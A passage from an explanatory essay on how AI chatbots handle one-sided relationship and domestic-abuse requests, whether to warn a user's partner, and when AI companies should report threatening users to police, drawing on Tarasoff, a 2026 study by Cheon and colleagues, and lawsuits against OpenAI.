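A model can help with relationships even when it hears only one side, because many ordinary requests are one-sided. *TrustMI* lists complaints about neighbours, notes to a child's teacher and difficult conversations with an employee, and assistants can help with all of these. The model can help a user express an opinion as the user's own, but it should be much more careful about adding its own verdict, because the user may present that verdict as independent support.

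Hearing only one side also limits what a model can conclude about a user who makes a dual-use request. Asking "Are you safe?" is sometimes useful, but someone whose partner is reading over her shoulder can't answer honestly, so it is better to give safety information first and make any question optional.

Even so, a cautious model will sometimes refuse a victim something she needs. Suppose a woman's ex has told a friend by text that he plans to take the children abroad, and she can still get into his account. The model can't verify any of this. It can explain how to reach the police or a family lawyer urgently, and how to write down what she already knows, but this may be slower than reading the messages herself. In that case, the rule against secret access would harm her. The argument for the rule is that a model can't make an exception for her without making one for everyone who tells the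 same story, including her ex.

### Whether to warn the partner

A model shouldn't contact a user's partner on its own initiative. It has only one person's account and can't be sure who would read a warning. If a woman tells a chatbot that she has fantasised about pushing her violent husband down the stairs, a warning to him could get her killed. Trained people should decide whether to warn a partner, and only when the threat is serious.

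The argument for sometimes breaking a user's confidence resembles the reasoning behind *Tarasoff*, the California ruling on therapists whose patients threaten someone. The therapist may be the only person who knows of the danger, and the intended victim can't protect herself from a threat she doesn't know about. Confidentiality matters partly because patients might otherwise hide violent thoughts from someone who could help. The arguments for disclosure and for confidentiality both apply to chatbots. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge risk, while a company has to identify a few dangerous users from an enormous number of conversations.

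*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites Lior's proposal for a narrow duty on AI companies to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff* and decided case by case. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company, though British Columbia is now suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

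Cheon and colleagues propose conditions for reporting a user to the police without being asked. The harm must be serious and physical. Normally it should also be imminent and the target identifiable, with a narrow exception when someone is clearly preparing an attack. The judgement must rest on facts in the conversation, and a person must review it before any report is made. The company should publish the factors it uses to decide whether to report, and hand over only the information that is necessary.

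These conditions would cover Darren Zhou's plans, at least once they seemed imminent, but not the reports on Jane Doe. For harassment like that, a company can suspend the account and answer the victim's complaint without telling the police what the user wrote.

The study also examined 27 public documents from six American companies. Only OpenAI limited its reports to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and no company required an identifiable target. But the study covers only reports to the authorities and excludes those prompted by a complaint from someone like Doe, so it offers little guidance on when to warn the person in danger.

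American health privacy rules let health professionals disclose a serious and imminent threat to people who could help prevent it, including the target. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for threats it already considers serious enough to report. It would usually be safer for the police to warn the target, because they can check who she is and whether contacting her would put her in more danger. She would need to know about the threat, but not everything else the user had confided.

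A lower threshold for reports would catch more stalkers, but it would also expose more people who were only venting. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman after she told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun and Anthropic alerted the authorities. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws on threats assume another person could see the threat, so it is unclear whether words written only to an AI count.

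Flagging more conversations could also delay OpenAI's response to the most dangerous ones, unless it has enough trained reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it already had.
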